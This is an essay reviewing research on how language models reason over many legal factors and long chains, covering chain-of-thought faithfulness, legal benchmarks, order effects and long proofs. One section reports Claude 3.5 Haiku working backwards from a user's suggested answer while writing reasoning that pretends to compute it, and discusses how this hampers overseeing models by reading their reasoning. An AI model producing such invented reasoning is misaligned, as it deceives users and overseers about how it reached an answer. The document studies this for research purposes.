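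This is evidence that the course of the written reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that "Wait" itself carries part of the solution. Blocking a word changes everything the model writes afterwards, and "Wait" may help because the model tends to check its previous steps after writing it. The comparison with random tokens would be less informative if the models rarely needed those tokens.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided models' written solutions to mathematics problems into eight kinds of operation, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. A classifier that used the internal state of Qwen3-8B distinguished these operations with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best classifier that used only the words. Wording therefore explains less here than in the study of legal factors.

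Jeong and colleagues then blocked the model's access to earlier reasoning and found that the internal signal for an operation, at the point where it begins, depends on the steps before it. This is direct evidence of serial dependence, but the experiment measured the signal rather than the final answer. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 assigned them and agreed with most human annotators on only 64 of 84 sampled steps.

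### Cues that the written reasoning leaves out

Levy and colleagues also cite studies in which the written reasoning omitted something that had influenced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and the last step was to multiply that cosine by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, as though it had calculated the cosine.

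The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 and for division by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model produced steps that led to that answer. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

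Masking could also have exposed this cue. If a researcher hid the suggestion and had the model write new reasoning, the answer would probably change, and the interaction analysis would attribute that change to a single phrase. But an order distribution would group this effect with legitimate order-one effects, such as that of "bit" on a charge of assault. The trace shows how the model used the phrase and that its written account was wrong.

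A model's explanation after the fact can also be wrong in a less deceptive way. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. The graph instead showed the rough estimate and the lookup of the last digit.

### Reasoning text as the state of a computation

Levy and colleagues describe how a model's written reasoning can help it find the right answer without being an explanation of how the model found it. They ask readers to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing their memory every ten seconds. In each round, the person solving the problem can read the board and add one word. Someone in this position would probably write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and do much of the thinking without recording it.

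A language model is in a similar position, because only the text carries new information from one forward pass to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the text as a state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. A state doesn't have to record how the process reached it.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes the sequence needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but somebody who sees only the list can't tell what formula the program used. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but the text would mislead anyone who took it literally.

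These examples show what is possible, but the paper does not measure how often language models do anything similar. Levy and colleagues also go too far when they state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, because in the square-root problem the written step matched the calculation that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

Text that misdescribes a model's computation can still carry its intermediate results, so unfaithful long-chain reasoning isn't necessarily just word-matching. This also complicates the proposal by Korbak and colleagues to oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning. A hard task may force a model to use the text as working memory, but an overseer may not be able to understand what it writes there.

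In a legal case, the danger is that the model's written argument cites only Andy's bite and Charlie's injury while its verdict depends on Bob's shovel. Researchers could test for this by removing the shovel from the case, having the model write its reasoning again several times, and comparing the verdicts.

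## Behavioural tests of whether models combine many factors and many steps

Researchers can also study reasoning by changing the number of facts or steps in a problem and scoring the answers. These tests need only a model's output, so they cover larger and newer models than interaction analysis has reached. However, a wrong answer can have several causes. The model may have failed to use a relevant fact, made an error partway through a chain of steps, or not learned the law.

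### Comparing a case with a precedent

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, largely ruled out missing legal knowledge by putting all the rules in the prompt. They used the CATO catalogue, which arranges trade-secret factors in a hierarchy. Facts at the bottom, such as whether a company took security measures, support or weaken broader concerns, such as whether the company tried to keep its information secret. Those concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret.

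In their worked example, Company A sues a former employee for stealing a trade secret. The employee knew the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. In an earlier case, Company B lost a similar lawsuit because it had no security measures. Company A's lawyer therefore needs a difference that makes the earlier case a poor guide. The waiver only makes A's position worse than B's. The employee's knowledge is more useful because it supports the concern that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which supports the issue of a confidential relationship. Company B had no evidence on either, so A's lawyer can emphasize the difference. If B had had other evidence of notice and still lost, the employee's lawyer could downplay the difference.

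A difference is significant if one side can stress it and the other can't play it down. The researchers generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors per case. A program worked out the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that were correct.

| Model | List the relevant differences | Judge one difference | List all significant differences |
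|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100 | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.82 | 11.46 |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100 | 30.04 | 0.00 |

All but the last of these models could reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 used about 7,000 tokens per case on the hardest task. The gap between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that writing out steps helps a lot, although the versions also differ in their training.

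None of these tasks needs a very long chain of reasoning. To judge one difference, a model follows it up the hierarchy, looks for similar support in the other case, and checks whether an opposing fact cancels any weak support. Listing all the significant differences mainly requires more of these checks, so models seem to fail more by not considering enough facts than by not reasoning through enough steps. For example, gpt-oss-120b once overlooked a fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue by another route.

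Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. The case for which the paper prints excerpts of the models' reasoning has four differences to judge. If Qwen3's reasoning version had a 78.66% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, it would get all four right 38% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. The same calculation predicts 72% for GPT-5, which achieved only 23%.

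The cases in the third task may be harder, since the researchers generated them separately. The models may also have interpreted a rule differently from how the marking program applied it. The scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b differed widely on single judgments but were almost equally low on the full list, which a shared misreading could explain. The paper describes the rule for playing down a difference in two ways. According to the prompt, the alternative support should be in the other case, but according to the worked example, it should be in the current one. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of a general failure to combine factors than they seem.

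Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues also emphasise that models spent more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. When judging one difference, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used more tokens for right answers on both of the harder tasks. Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a hard case can make a model both reason longer and fail more often.

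Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which accuracy on simple counting problems with distracting details fell as models reasoned for longer. On logic puzzles, the decline was steeper when models set their own reasoning length than when the researchers imposed a fixed framework. Differences in puzzle difficulty could explain this contrast, since models that set their own reasoning length probably reason longer on the puzzles that are hardest for them.

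### Whether the order of the evidence matters

The order in which a judge hears the same evidence should not change the verdict. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether it changes models' judgments, using six simplified Polish criminal cases. The models read an incriminating part and an exonerating part of each case, in one order or the other, and then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, they also gave a rating after the first part. The human results come from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

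| Rater and procedure | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave more weight to whatever came last, but GPT-5.2 did so much less than the other two. The exact differences are slightly uncertain because the cases were assigned at random, and some appeared more often in one order than the other. Bessis and colleagues corrected for this in their statistical tests and still found an effect of order in both models.

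The instructions allowed no text before or after the rating, so neither model could write out its reasoning in the answer. GPT-5.2 ran with default settings except for temperature, and the paper doesn't say whether the model reasoned internally first. Telling the models to reason carefully reduced the effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points but did not reliably change it in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39.

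A lack of breadth, depth or legal knowledge can't easily explain these results, because the models had the same facts in both orders and could draw on both parts. The fault lies in how they weighed the facts, which makes it a problem of validity. The results also count against a literal reading of Chen and colleagues' comparison with a bag-of-words classifier, at least for these two models, because such a classifier would give identical ratings in both orders. Interaction analysis would miss this effect of order because it hides phrases without moving them.

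The extra rating gave GPT-4o no new facts, yet it raised the final rating in both orders, possibly because the model anchored on its own earlier number. A written intermediate result can therefore influence a later answer without improving it.

### Missed issues and faulty deductions

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that models write out for longer cases. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the court's final order at the top and the smaller questions it depended on below. The researchers checked and corrected the trees for the 300 cases in the test set.

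In one case, an insured person died with a rice cake in their mouth, and the beneficiaries claimed 54 million won from the insurer. They had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Choking would count as external, but the deceased had a history of fainting after drinking, and the post-mortem gave the cause of death as undetermined. The court dismissed the claim because the beneficiaries had not proved that the deceased had choked.

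Two models got the case wrong in different ways. OpenAI's o3 recognised that choking was at issue but relied too heavily on a paramedic's notes and concluded that the rice cake was the cause. Lee and colleagues call this a deduction error. EXAONE 3.5, a smaller Korean model, never broke the claim down into the conditions for an insured accident, which they call a decomposition error. The models had to write out their reasoning, so neither mistake came from a lack of room to reason.

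Across the test set, GPT-4.1 answered the larger issue correctly 92% of the time when every sub-issue it mentioned was correct, 58% when it mentioned none of the sub-issues, and 34% when it got at least one wrong. This is what one would expect if the model built on its written steps, but the same pattern could arise if it chose a verdict first and then wrote steps to support it.

Lee and colleagues also found that models mentioned an issue less often the further it was from the final order in the tree, which suggests a lack of breadth, because models leave out details. When models did mention an issue, they were less likely to answer it correctly the closer it was to the final order. This looks more like a failure of depth, since conclusions near the final order depend on more of the earlier ones. Scores also fell as the number of issues in a case increased.

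Missing legal knowledge explains some of the omissions. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the statutes and precedents cited in the real judgment, its score for mentioning the right issues rose from 1.19 to 1.45 out of 2. Its total score rose from 4.02 to 4.63 out of 10, so many errors remained. In the original test, which used models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4.1 had the highest total, 5.71.

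In two studies, the accuracy of a model's predictions was a poor measure of how many relevant issues it considered. After training with LEGIT scores as rewards, Gemma predicted the final order more accurately but mentioned fewer issues. Conversely, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found that a prompt written by experts made GPT-5.4's reasoning on human rights cases more comprehensive without making its predictions more accurate.

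In a related test, *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models review Chinese criminal judgments with planted errors, such as a wrong charge or a sentence outside the legal limits. GPT-5.1 could tell whether a judgment contained an error 86% of the time, but its accuracy in correcting errors was only 51%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. Correcting a charge also requires knowledge of similar offences, so the result doesn't isolate a failure of reasoning. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before answering raised its accuracy on corrections from 66% to 73%, but a reasoning preview of Qwen3-Max did slightly worse than the ordinary version.

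### Noticing which facts are missing

The tests so far give a model a complete case, but people who ask for legal advice often leave out something important. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a fact is missing, ask a useful question about it and then predict the court's verdict. It uses complete and incomplete versions of consultations built from 432 Chinese civil judgments. The models tested include several from 2026, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

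Claude Opus 5 was the best at asking questions, but in about a quarter of the incomplete consultations it failed to ask a useful question in two attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the courts' verdicts was 0.43 when it answered the incomplete consultations directly, 0.52 when it could ask questions first, and 0.65 when it was given the complete versions.

For the three models named above, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared performance with the average number of legal provisions that courts cited in each type of dispute. In disputes that involved more provisions, the models were worse at noticing missing facts and asking about them. They did not report this relationship for predicting verdicts, so the result doesn't show that judgments also get worse with more provisions.

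Even for the questions, the number of provisions may not be the cause. The models had the most trouble when the missing facts concerned amounts of money. Such facts were common in service and finance contracts, which also involved many provisions. Gathering scattered figures might be harder than combining legal rules.

The models replied in ordinary dialogue, which gave them room to explain themselves, but the study compares models rather than amounts of reasoning. The models' failures probably reflect both breadth and legal knowledge, because a model must know what the law requires before it can notice that a required fact is missing. When the researchers constructed dialogues in which the models' questions failed to bring out the missing facts, all three models predicted verdicts less accurately than they had without asking any questions.

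These results are relevant to interaction analysis, which scores a chosen verdict on every masked version of a prompt, including versions for which the best reply would be a question. A lawyer who received a case with half its facts hidden would probably ask for them. In a preliminary test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged that an incomplete consultation lacked necessary information only 7.3% of the time and went straight to a verdict 41.3% of the time.

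### Earlier disputes over arithmetic and puzzles

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy varied and often fell. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy further. In one problem, models subtracted five kiwis from the total because the text mentioned that five were smaller than average. This was good evidence that a correct answer to a familiar problem could depend on the problem's wording, but the models tested are now old. The distracting details in the 2025 counting study and the unhelpful questions in *LexPilot* suggest that irrelevant text was still a problem for later models.

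*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks take 32,767.

A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* soon followed. According to Blackman's *Anthropic fires back* (2025), the reply argued that the tests had penalised models for formatting and limits on output length, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. It listed Anthropic's Claude Opus and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy as authors. Lawsen later described it as a joke, but that doesn't settle whether its objections were right.

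The length objection is partly right. Even at five tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution would take more than 160,000 tokens. But length limits can't explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would easily have fit. The Tower of Hanoi is also an imperfect test of serial depth, because a short formula gives any move directly from its number in the sequence. A model that fails to write thousands of moves may be losing its place in a long output rather than failing at reasoning that requires every earlier step.

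### Long proofs and long tasks

Mathematical results from 2026 are much stronger evidence about long chains. On 2 December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no.

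According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction starts with finite-dimensional spaces. It takes nilpotent operators, which send every point to zero when applied enough times, and joins them into increasingly large systems with small disturbances. The required operator is the limit of this process. The proof then assumes that this operator has an invariant subspace of the forbidden kind and derives a contradiction.

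CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* reports that the idea began with an OpenAI draft on a weaker problem. Claude read the draft on 5 November, and the proof was ready by 14 November. The published paper is five pages long, but a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has 3,640 lines. Lean's checker and two others accepted the main theorems, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, known results or earlier steps, so a model could not pass the check by writing sentences that merely resemble a proof.

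Some famous results are better evidence of long reasoning than others. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in more than two dimensions, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The formula fits in a social media post. Finding it may have taken a long search, but the formula alone doesn't show how many dependent steps the model took. The invariant subspace proof is more informative because readers can inspect its steps.

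There is also evidence from practical work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-Relevant Model Capabilities Are Improving Rapidly and Are Getting Harder to Measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An earlier METR update (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

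Suppose a 27-hour task consists of 27 one-hour stages, each of which depends on the one before, and the model can't correct its mistakes. It would have to get each stage right about 97.5% of the time to finish half of such tasks. In practice, models can run programs, see error messages and try again, so they can make more mistakes and still succeed.

Parts of a long task may be independent, so the task isn't necessarily one long chain. Time horizons also provide little information about near-perfect reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% success level would require many more, very short tasks. It also reports that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Still, a substantial software task usually requires a model to use its own earlier results, often over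 many steps.

Chen and colleagues' remark about long-chain reasoning is too broad if it applies to language models in general, because the invariant subspace proof shows that at least one model can reason in long chains. A narrower claim could still be true of the small models they studied, or of answers that a model gives without writing any steps.

The proof and the long tasks don't show that such immediate answers are well reasoned. Claude worked on the proof over several days and could write down intermediate results, whereas a one-word verdict has no space for them. A mathematician who can prove a difficult theorem may also answer poorly when asked for an immediate verdict.

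Failures are also easier to discard in mathematics and software, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps and a model can try again when its program doesn't run. A legal verdict gives no such signal, so bad reasons behind it are easier to miss.
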